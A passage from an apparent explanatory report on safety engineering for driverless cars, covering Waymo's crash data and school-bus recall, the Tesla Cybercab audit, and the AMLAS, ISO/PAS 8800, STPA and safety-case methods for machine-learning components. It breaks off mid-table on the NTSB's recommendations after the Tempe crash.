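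The remaining doubts seem too small to explain reductions this large. On the city streets where Waymo operates, its cars very probably injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

That conclusion covers a limited set of conditions. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five areas get almost no snow, but Waymo announced in July 2026 that it was preparing driverless operations in Denver, where snow is common. The figures pool every software release since the service began, so one bad release would barely change them.

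Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately. Any fatal crashes it counted are among the three serious ones. At the national rate, about three people would have died over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were no deadlier than the national average.

Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructed crashes between human drivers can't include deaths that only self-driving software would cause, for instance by dragging a pedestrian as the Cruise car did.

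### What Waymo does before a release

Waymo's publications describe much of what Uber lacked. Waymo (2020) describes hazard analysis from the beginning of development, along with scenario tests and simulated deployments. Waymo (2023) adds a safety case that divides hazards into three categories: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour, and the operation of the service.

Before Waymo releases new software to its fleet, staff from across the company compare the software's performance with targets they set in advance, according to slides by Victor (2021). They then make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval. The board can therefore block a release, though this power means little unless the board sometimes uses it. After the release, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), staff monitor whether the cars still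 meet the measures on which the approval depended.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) describes the decision on a new deployment as an assessment of the risk that remains. Waymo uses twelve criteria for this assessment. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready.

Outsiders can check far less of the hazard analysis than of the crash data. Waymo's downloadable files contain miles, crash reports, comparisons and locations, but no hazard analysis. Readers can use them to recalculate the 82 percent figure, but not to find out whether anyone had listed a particular hazard before a release.

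If Waymo has adopted safety engineering, as it says, its record of very few serious crashes also supports the critics' proposed remedy. But nobody can tell how much these methods contributed without comparing developers that use them with developers that don't.

### The school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a news report and opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

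Waymo explained the problem in a recall filing that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved it on.

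| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known pass caused by the change |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected cars receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |
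| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into the recall |

As with the Mars Polar Lander, the problem came from how two parts worked together. The rule to keep out of a bus's way is sensible, and it apparently hadn't caused this problem until Waymo changed the predictions. The filing doesn't specify whether the new prediction method was learned.

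The release evidently shipped with the hazard. An analyst who repeated STPA after the change would have asked when it is unsafe for a stopped car to start moving again. A school bus with its stop arm out is an obvious answer, since traffic law has a specific rule for it. It would have been harder to foresee that a new prediction method would trigger the old feature, but a test with a stopped school bus could still have revealed the problem.

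Waymo's monitoring worked better once the cars were on the road. It detected the first known pass, and every affected car had new software eight weeks later. This is still fly-fix-fly, although the fix was fast and Waymo reported no collisions.

The Austin school district had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. In one, according to the district's letter as quoted by The Robot Report, a student had just crossed in front of the car and "was still in the road". The district asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether Waymo would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company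 considered its software fix sufficient and would not suspend service.

### Did the fix work?

Austin officials cited at least three more passes after the fix was complete (The Washington Times, 2025), and the district's count had reached 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later school bus passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority" of the incidents it identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total confidential.

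The fix may have made the passes less frequent even though "a majority" came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the following year contained roughly four times as many school weeks. If NHTSA counted incidents across that whole year, most of them could have come after the fix even if the passes had become 70 percent less frequent. To judge the fix, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period, as well as how many they passed.

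Even a large reduction in crashes wouldn't mean that Waymo had dealt with the whole hazard. The clearest evidence is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account of the January incident. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children in Austin. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

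Waymo's November fix addressed the old feature but not the assistant's wrong answer. In a fault tree with "the car passes a stopped school bus" as the top event, the two would be separate branches under an OR gate, so either alone could cause the event.

In STPA, the remote assistant would be another controller, whose understanding of the scene can be wrong. After the Cruise crash, Koopman suggested making a car wait for remote staff to confirm that it could move. The Austin incident shows that this confirmation needs its own safeguard. For example, Waymo could require a second person to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. An independent audit cited by Waymo found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but good procedures don't guarantee that every answer will be right.

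### What the passes don't prove

NHTSA's recall query does not establish that the remedy failed, and the agency may conclude that it worked. Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if it reflects what the cars did, but citations also depend on cameras and on what the police pursue. In the recall filing, Waymo reported that no collisions had occurred and that the car's systems for detecting people had kept working while it passed the buses.

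Human drivers break this law too. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses. A fair comparison would need the share of stopped buses that each group passes, which the filings don't include.

But the lack of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe. If 19 passes caused no collision, the chance of a collision on each pass could still be as high as about one in seven. Waymo's crash comparison can't show whether the passes were safe either, because it leaves out passes without a collision.

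A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in a separate incident that NHTSA (2026) is investigating. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV during morning drop-off, and Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. This closely resembles the example of the wheelchair user behind a parked van, except that there were more signs that somebody might step out. The investigation doesn't establish that the car was going too fast, but a hazard analysis of school streets would have to set a speed for passing double-parked vehicles.

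### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways. Earlier in 2026, it recalled thousands of cars after some drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, the California DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.

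Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning places where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that in the second case the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This resembles the school-bus problem, since the car stops correctly and then moves too soon. A team that had treated the buses as one example of a broader hazard, in which the car moves off while someone has the authority to hold it, might have looked for this case as well.

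Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy. Its crash comparison excludes freeways, so it would not have reflected this hazard even if someone had been hurt.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On the same day, NHTSA opened audit query AQ26002, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

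Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA is examining the process and technical data behind Tesla's certification, particularly how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

The standards mostly cover the vehicle and its equipment, such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, and don't assess how well software drives in traffic. A Cybercab could meet every standard and still drive past stopped school buses, or drive very well while breaking a rule about mirrors that nobody on board would use for driving. The query is therefore not evidence of how well or badly the Cybercab drives. It may be evidence about Tesla's habits, because safety engineers expect a company to justify in writing any decision that a safety rule doesn't apply.

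Tesla's crash record will take time to become useful. Every operator of driverless cars has to report injury crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of driverless miles in each area. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in Austin have 0.17 serious crashes per million miles. A new fleet would need to drive about 18 million miles there without a serious crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers, which could take a small fleet years. Tesla can't use Waymo's record as evidence of its own safety, because the two companies use different cars, software and release procedures. Early passengers and other road users have to rely on whatever safety work Tesla did before release.

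### Outcomes or process?

Waymo calls its data "unequivocal" and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries because of its service. In an earlier update, it calculated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. People who judge by outcomes can argue that avoiding these injuries matters more than whether anyone completed a hazard analysis. Waymo also cites a RAND modeling study in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

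*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that a United Nations regulation and a European Union regulation use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. It remains unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

A good average can hide a serious hazard, which is one reason to judge the process. Suppose a new release causes one additional serious crash every 50 million miles. Waymo's rate of serious crashes would almost triple, from 0.011 to 0.031 per million miles, but would still be about 85 percent below the human rate. At four million miles a week, the new hazard would seriously injure or kill someone about every three months. Safety engineers would want to find and fix it, even though the cars would still be much safer than human drivers overall.

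Waymo doesn't rely on outcomes alone either. It says that its safety framework and safety case have to establish whether the cars are "safe enough" before a release, and that its crash comparison is not meant to do so. The crash record then serves as a check on that process. The record has been favourable so far, which makes it hard to argue that developers who rely heavily on machine learning can't build a car that is safer than human drivers on city streets. It is much weaker evidence that they find hazards before release, because Waymo released the August 2025 software while its overall record was excellent.

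The Austin school district's request shows how the two positions can lead to different decisions. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in the city have about 2.7 more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. Suppose Waymo drove a hypothetical 50,000 miles a week there at school travel times, and people would otherwise have driven those miles. Suspending the service at those times would add about one injury crash every seven weeks. If only outcomes matter, Waymo was right to refuse unless the passes were likely to hurt more people than the extra crashes would.

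A safety engineer could reply that Waymo knew of the hazard and had not yet shown that its fix worked. Under SOTIF, developers in such cases should change the system or restrict its use, and the restriction could have been much narrower than the one the district wanted. Waymo might have kept its cars off school-bus routes at those times until it had verified the fix, and continued to serve the rest of the city.

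## How can a machine-learning team build hazard analysis into its work?

Hazard analysis improves a learned component only if its results reach the people who choose the training data and decide when to release a new version. In the STPA example of the parked van, the analysis produced a requirement that the car, at 30 mph at night, must detect a wheelchair user from at least 20 metres away and begin braking within half a second. A team can use this requirement when it chooses and labels data, scores the model, decides whether to release it and monitors it on the road.

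### The six stages of AMLAS

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure, developed at the University of York, for building hazard analysis into machine-learning work. The right-hand column shows the procedure applied to the wheelchair requirement.

| Stage | What the team does | Wheelchair example |
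|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the car's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet | The detector reports the person, and other software commands the brakes |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Report the person within 0.2 seconds, whatever the type of wheelchair |
| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Night scenes with wheelchairs coming out from behind parked vehicles |
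| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and records the reasons for each choice | Prefer the model with the fewest late detections, even if another has higher recall |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers use data that the developers have never seen | New streets, new people and new wheelchairs |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the component inside the car and plans for its likely errors | Crossings with a dummy on a closed course |

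The team adds a part to the safety case after each stage and returns to an earlier stage when a test fails. In one of the guide's examples, a model makes more mistakes in bright sunlight, so the team goes back and collects more sunny images.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than planning software that learns from rewards in a simulator.

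### ISO/PAS 8800 and the step before it

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, takes a similar approach. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers first derive safety requirements for the AI from the requirements the car's designers have allocated to it, a definition of the inputs it will receive, safety analyses, and any functional insufficiencies that appear in operation. They then design the AI, verify and validate it, and monitor its performance for as long as the car is in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies the specification, together with ISO 26262, to software that estimates a battery's charge.

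Both procedures start after somebody has analysed the safety of the whole car. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as an input. Nolte and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this analysis is complete and provides no method for connecting it to the AI. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers of Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a human to take over, don't yet have the detailed targets that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes.

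A team could therefore work through every stage and never consider the parked van, unless an earlier hazard analysis had identified it.

### Specifying data and labels

Under AMLAS, data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data for the wheelchair requirement would come from the car's own cameras at night. The outdoor images collected by Liu and colleagues don't meet this standard, because the camera was on a four-metre pole in a car park and the people in the wheelchairs were graduate students who don't normally use them. The images might still be useful for training. Several large driving datasets, including Waymo's public one, don't label people with mobility aids separately.

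Complete data would cover manual and powered wheelchairs, people pushing them, different parked vehicles, and distances from perhaps 5 to 40 metres. It should also include poor-quality images. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified wheelchair types well in clear images but less well in images the researchers had strongly blurred. For balance, the team could set a minimum number of separate encounters for each combination it considers dangerous.

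Accuracy depends on the labelling rules, and this requirement needs at least three:

- Label an occupied wheelchair as a person who can move, including when somebody is pushing it. Liu and colleagues label the pusher, the seated person and the pair separately, so a team can combine them later.
- Mark the part of the person or wheelchair closest to the car's lane. This is often a footrest, which comes out from behind the van before the person's body does.
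- Start the clock in the first frame that shows any part of the person or wheelchair. Otherwise two labellers could disagree about whether the same detection was late.

The way a team resolves disagreements between labellers can greatly affect how many errors a model makes. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing eye disease that made 30 percent fewer errors when specialists settled the correct labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

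### Why per-frame scores mislead

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of five misses in a row is:

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million

Now suppose that a second detector misses every frame in 1 percent of encounters, perhaps because the wheelchair has an unusual shape. The probability of five misses in a row is then at least 1 in 100, more than 30,000 times higher than for the first detector. If the second detector misses about 4 percent of frames in all other encounters, its overall miss rate is still 5 percent, so both detectors would have the same per-frame score.

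Misses do cluster in practice. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) tested a pedestrian detector in simulation, and the detector missed 0.17 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, about 0.003 percent of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual figure was 0.21 percent, about 70 times higher.

A common remedy for detector errors, taking the majority result over several frames, is weaker when the errors are correlated. AMLAS gives the example of a car that uses this method with a detector that is right in only 80 percent of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. But if the detector misses the same people in every frame, voting doesn't help them.

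*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle, in which the length of detection gaps affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection. A car with a fairly poor detector could avoid a crash if each gap was short enough.

Tracking software covers short gaps in detection by storing where an object was. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Independent errors would almost never produce 14 misses in a row, so a team should look for encounters in which the detector misses the object throughout. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) proposes measuring how often trackers keep following the same pedestrian through a gap of a given length.

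### Weighting misses by consequence

The cost of a late detection depends on how much room the car has. At 30 mph, with the half-second delay that the requirement allows and braking at 7 m/s², additional missed frames would have these results:

| Additional frames missed, at 10 per second | Person appears 20 m away | Person appears 40 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car stops in time | Car stops in time |
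| 1 | Hits them at 8 mph | Car stops in time |
| 3 | Hits them at 16 mph | Car stops in time |
| 5 | Hits them at 21 mph | Car stops in time |
| 10 | Hits them at 30 mph | Car stops in time |

A team could build this into its score. If uᵢ is the speed at which the car would hit the person in test encounter i, or zero if it would stop in time, then over N encounters:

hazard-weighted score = (1/N) Σ uᵢ²

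The formula squares the speed because a collision's energy grows with the square of speed. Suppose version A of the detector is five frames late in 10 of 1,000 encounters, all at 20 metres, and version B is five frames late in 50 of 1,000, all at 40 metres. Version A scores about 4.4 and version B scores zero, even though version B misses more frames. The score is still an average, so the team would also need a limit for each type of road user.

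Salay and colleagues make the link to the whole car more formally. In their safety case, the team first identifies driving scenarios in which the car could do something dangerous, then the patterns of misses that would make it do so. One such pattern might be a miss within 20 metres in at least 30 percent of frames. The team then sets a limit on how often each pattern may occur.

In April 2024, specialists in aviation, cars, machine learning and safety met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss problems like this. Their report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), calls a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction in terms, because safety is a property of the whole system. It recommends attaching metrics to requirements instead of components. It also says that how component scores relate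 to the safety of the whole car is an unsolved problem, so a formula like the one above is at best a rough guide.

### Setting a release threshold

The 3/n rule for test driving also works for encounters. If the detector is on time in all of 300 separate encounters, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of late detections is about 1 percent. The team must count encounters, not frames, because 50 images of the same person crossing provide little more evidence than one.

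Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how often the situation arises. Suppose a wheelchair user comes out 20 metres ahead of a car once in every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and detects the person too late in 1 percent of these encounters would hit somebody about every two and a half weeks. Getting the limit down to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 encounters without a late detection, and that many would be hard to stage or record.

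The team can also change how the car drives. At 20 mph, the car needs only about 10 metres to stop, so if somebody appears 20 metres away, the detector can miss them for about another second and the car can still stop in time. A team that can only retrain the detector can't make this change, which is one reason to include the people responsible for planning in the same hazard analysis.

### Failure modes and unfamiliar inputs

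The team can extend its FMEA of the detector by tracing each wrong output to the training data or labels and choosing a response. The list might begin like this:

| Wrong output | Possible cause | What the car does | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reported five frames late | Few training images of partly hidden wheelchairs | Brakes too late | Collect such images, and pass parked vehicles more slowly |
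| Occupied wheelchair reported as a stationary object | Inconsistent labels | Expects it to stay beside the van | Correct the labelling rule and relabel |
| Person reported too far from the lane | Labels mark the middle of the wheelchair | Passes too close | Mark the nearest point |
| Person reported who isn't there | Few training images of similar-looking objects | Brakes hard in front of a lorry | Add such images, and compare with another sensor |

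Fault injection can show what the car would do after each of these errors. The team also needs to analyze those responses for new hazards. For example, waiting for another sensor to confirm that a detected object is a person could recreate the delay that Uber built into its software.

A team can mostly only guess at what would cause a learned model to fail. Troubitsyna and colleagues explain that engineers decide what to control and test in hardware and conventional software by using well-tested models of how these fail. Nobody has an equivalent theory for learned models.

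No list will cover everything the car meets, so many developers also try to detect unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving. A neural network's own confidence is an unreliable guide. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) warn in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that networks can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from their training. One alternative is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary. In a steering example they cite, each estimate took 128 runs, which may be too slow for a moving car.

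### Simple checkers around complex software

A runtime monitor could brake for any solid object that lidar finds in the car's path, so it wouldn't need to recognise a wheelchair or rely on the detector's label.

*Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026) uses this idea because it is hard to search a list of objects for something that isn't on it. The software instead compares the planned path with a separate map of occupied space. If the list leaves out a person, the planned path will probably run through an occupied part of the map.

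*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor like this can be the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires, even if engineers can't verify the learned component. But *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving: A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) acknowledges that a monitor simpler than the main perception software can catch only some of its errors.

The Dagstuhl participants had other doubts. The system needs a way to choose between the monitor and the learned component when they disagree. A strict monitor may stop the car so often that the system loses much of the benefit of machine learning. Combining several learned components might make the whole system more dependable, but the group thought engineers still needed to work out how to find the components' common causes of failure. The parked van is an obvious one, since it can hide a person from the cameras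 and the lidar at the same time.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that performs emergency braking for pedestrians, and it runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues built it with Swedish industry partners and released its code, data and safety case. They deliberately chose very easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK doesn't cover people who are sitting or lying down, so it would not meet the wheelchair requirement.

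The team began with a prototype and a hazard analysis workshop, which identified two main hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't one (ghost braking). The team considered ghost braking much harder for a driver to counteract. They used these hazards to set numerical requirements, including a miss rate of at most 7 percent within 50 metres and at most one false alarm per 1,000 images within 80 metres. A formal review of the requirements then added two that the team had left out: the detector must work for people of any size and for people of any appearance.

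The data came from 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios with eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three of these figures, and engineers from another company tested it on three different ones: a businesswoman, a child and a road worker.

The detector alone missed very few people but raised too many false alarms. SMIRK therefore has a second network, which tries to reconstruct part of each image and rejects the detection if the result differs too much from the original. A large difference suggests that the object is unlike anything in the training data. Results within 80 metres on the independent test data were:

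| | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians, out of about 152,000 | 210 | 2,972 |

The check solved the false-alarm problem but made misses 14 times more common. Over all distances, the road worker accounted for more than nine-tenths of the increase, with misses rising from 54 to 2,600. The published analysis doesn't explain this, but the cause may be the worker's clothing, since the three training figures wore casual or business clothes. SMIRK also ignores an object permanently after rejecting it once, so one wrong rejection could stop the car from braking for a person at all.

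The overall miss rate still met the requirement, and a human driver could brake if SMIRK didn't. The same tradeoff might be bad in a driverless car.

The safety case is also inconsistent about the detector's required performance. It requires that in 99 percent of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame, but the tests used a limit of 97 percent. The complete system achieved 97.7 percent, so it passed the tests but failed the requirement as written. This may be only an editing mistake, but the project's reviews didn't catch it.

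SMIRK detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity in each of 25 simulated crossings, but the car still hit two pedestrians, which a better detector could not have prevented. One of them had started 20 metres away and run towards the car, which was travelling at 36 mph.

The example shows that a machine-learning team can follow AMLAS from start to finish, and that even a very simple system needs a large safety case. It is weaker evidence that the resulting system is safe, because simulated roads contain only what the programmers put there. Borg and colleagues also found industry partners very reluctant to attach their names to anything that might suggest liability, which may help explain why complete examples are rare.

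### A field measure that triggers review

After release, the team needs to know whether the assumptions in its safety case hold on real streets. For the wheelchair requirement, it could count the encounters in which the car detected somebody more than 0.2 seconds after they came into view. Because the detector can't log a person it hasn't detected, the team could replay each recording backwards from the moment of detection to see when the person first appeared, and search the lidar data for moving objects that never received a label.

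The team should decide in advance what result would trigger a review. Suppose the safety case assumes that 1 detection in 1,000 is late. The team would then expect an average of 0.5 late detections in the first 500 encounters. Three or more would occur only about 1.4 percent of the time if the assumption were true, so three would be a sensible trigger.

Nolte and colleagues argue that a developer must make a new assessment when evidence contradicts a development assumption, and in severe cases must ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem. Troubitsyna and colleagues suggest treating the safety case as a prior belief and updating it with field data. By tracking individual claims, such as one about the share of late detections, a team could find out which part of the argument was wrong well before there were enough crashes to tell.

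### Can language models draft the analysis?

The position paper by Hong, Timperley and Kästner proposes using language models to automate parts of STPA, with people checking the critical steps. It illustrates the idea with an example, which can't show how often the models' output would be wrong or incomplete.

A fair test would compare a model's draft with a list that experts had written independently. Suppose the experts identify 40 genuine hazards. The model lists 60, of which reviewers accept 50, and 25 of those are also on the experts' list. The model has then missed 15 hazards that the experts found, found 25 that they missed, and invented 10. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards there are in total:

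40 × 50 / 25 = 80

The two lists together contain 65, so about 15 would remain undiscovered. Borg and colleagues used a technique of this kind to estimate how much work remained after several people had reviewed SMIRK's requirements separately. The estimate assumes the lists are independent. A language model was probably trained on published hazard analyses, so it may miss the same things as the experts, and the true total could be higher.

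An invented safeguard is a worse mistake than an invented hazard, which mostly wastes a reviewer's time. For example, the draft might rule out the parked van as a hazard because "radar will detect the person", when the van blocks the radar too.

The Dagstuhl participants thought AI could help find gaps in specifications and suggest test cases, but warned against relying blindly on its analysis. Such reliance is known as automation complacency, which also affected Uber's test drivers. Engineers can reduce this risk by writing their own list of hazards before they see the AI's.

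## Which changes in organisation and regulation would help?

Managers can ignore a machine-learning team's hazard analysis even when it is good. At Cruise, engineering and safety staff asked about grounding the fleet after the San Francisco crash, and two executives refused. Safety therefore also depends on who in a company has the power to act on a known hazard, and on what the law requires the company to disclose to outsiders.

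### How a safety management system works

Aviation regulators divide a safety management system into four parts. Safety policy names the people accountable for safety, up to the chief executive. Risk management is the routine for finding hazards, rating them and choosing controls. Safety assurance checks whether those controls work in service, and safety promotion covers training and communication.

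Suppose a remote assistant notices that the company's cars pass double-parked vans too fast on one street. The assistant files a report, and a safety engineer enters the hazard in a log with a severity, an owner and a deadline. The owner, perhaps the head of planning software, proposes a lower speed. Somebody outside the planning team checks that the change works and doesn't create a new hazard, such as hard braking in front of a lorry. The entry stays open until that check is complete. A few weeks later, staff look at driving logs to see whether the cars slow down.

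A company can have all of this on paper without it ever changing a release. Several arrangements make the system harder to ignore:

- A safety lead can stop a release or a test drive, and answers to the chief executive or the board instead of the head of the product. An executive who overrules the safety lead has to sign a written reason.
- Employees can report hazards and their own mistakes without punishment. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and controllers since 1976, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it promptly.
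- Every release comes with a list of its open hazards, and nobody can close a hazard that they own.
- Reviewers from outside the project can see the logs, test results and staff they ask for, and their pay doesn't depend on the release date.
- Machine-learning staff and safety engineers train together, for example by working backwards from a real near miss to the training data and the design rules behind it.

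Joint training has the least evidence behind it. The interviews and workshops with practitioners suggest that machine-learning developers and safety engineers know too little about each other's work, but none of those studies tested whether training them together helps.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety management system deals with hazards continuously, while a safety case covers a particular car in a particular place. The case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. For a car that passes parked vehicles at night, one small part might look like this:

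| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops before it reaches anyone who comes out from behind a parked vehicle at least 15 metres ahead, on a wet or dry road |
| Argument | The car passes parked vehicles at 20 mph or less and starts braking within half a second, so it needs about 14.5 metres on a wet road |
| Evidence | Speed logs, 300 staged encounters without a late detection, and wet-road braking tests |
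| Assumptions | The staged encounters resemble real ones, and the tyres are in good condition |

When the reasoning is laid out like this, each step can be challenged. By the 3/n rule, 300 encounters without a late detection only show that the rate of late detections is probably below 1 percent, so the claim is too strong. It also leaves out anyone who appears less than 15 metres ahead, and the company would need a separate argument about how often that happens and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

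UL 4600, first published in 2020 and now in its third edition, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. It contains long lists of hazards, pitfalls and topics, including learned components, maintenance, other road users and the company's safety culture. The developer has to address the relevant items in the safety case or justify leaving them out. The standard doesn't prescribe a sensor, a type of software or a number of test miles. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements from the road that show whether the claims still hold. The assessor judges whether the case is complete and well argued, but does not certify that the car is safe.

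The lists could be very useful to a team that has never done a hazard analysis, because they include things the team might not think of. They can also tempt a company to treat the safety case as a form to fill in.

### Leveson's objection

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson identified confirmation bias as a more basic problem than lazy form-filling. She argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and discount the rest. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

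The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and nobody caught the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

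Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. One is to put the doubts into the document. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed listing every reason a claim might be false, called a defeater, and trying to eliminate each one. In the parked-van example, defeaters might include wet leaves on the road, dirt on a camera, and staged tests that all used the same wheelchair. If the team eliminates nine of twelve defeaters, readers can see the three that remain. Eliminating nine doesn't make the claim 75 percent likely to be true, because some doubts matter far more than others and the list leaves out any that nobody thought of.

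Another response is to bring in an independent assessor. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, but the adviser signed it off without having read the contractor's reports. An assessor only helps if they have the expertise to find a flaw, the time to look for one, and no reason to fear reporting it.

The remaining answer to confirmation bias, and I think the best in this debate, is to tie each claim in a safety case to a measurement that could prove it false. UL 4600 calls these measurements safety performance indicators. If a safety case claims that cars stay stopped for a school bus until its stop arm folds away, a single car that drives past while the arm is out proves the claim false, however persuasive the document was.

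It works regardless of the attitude of the people who wrote the safety case, but the evidence is available only after release, and somebody still has to act on it.

### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB sent recommendations to two governments, an association of state officials and Uber (NTSB, 2019), but it can't force anyone to follow its advice.

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
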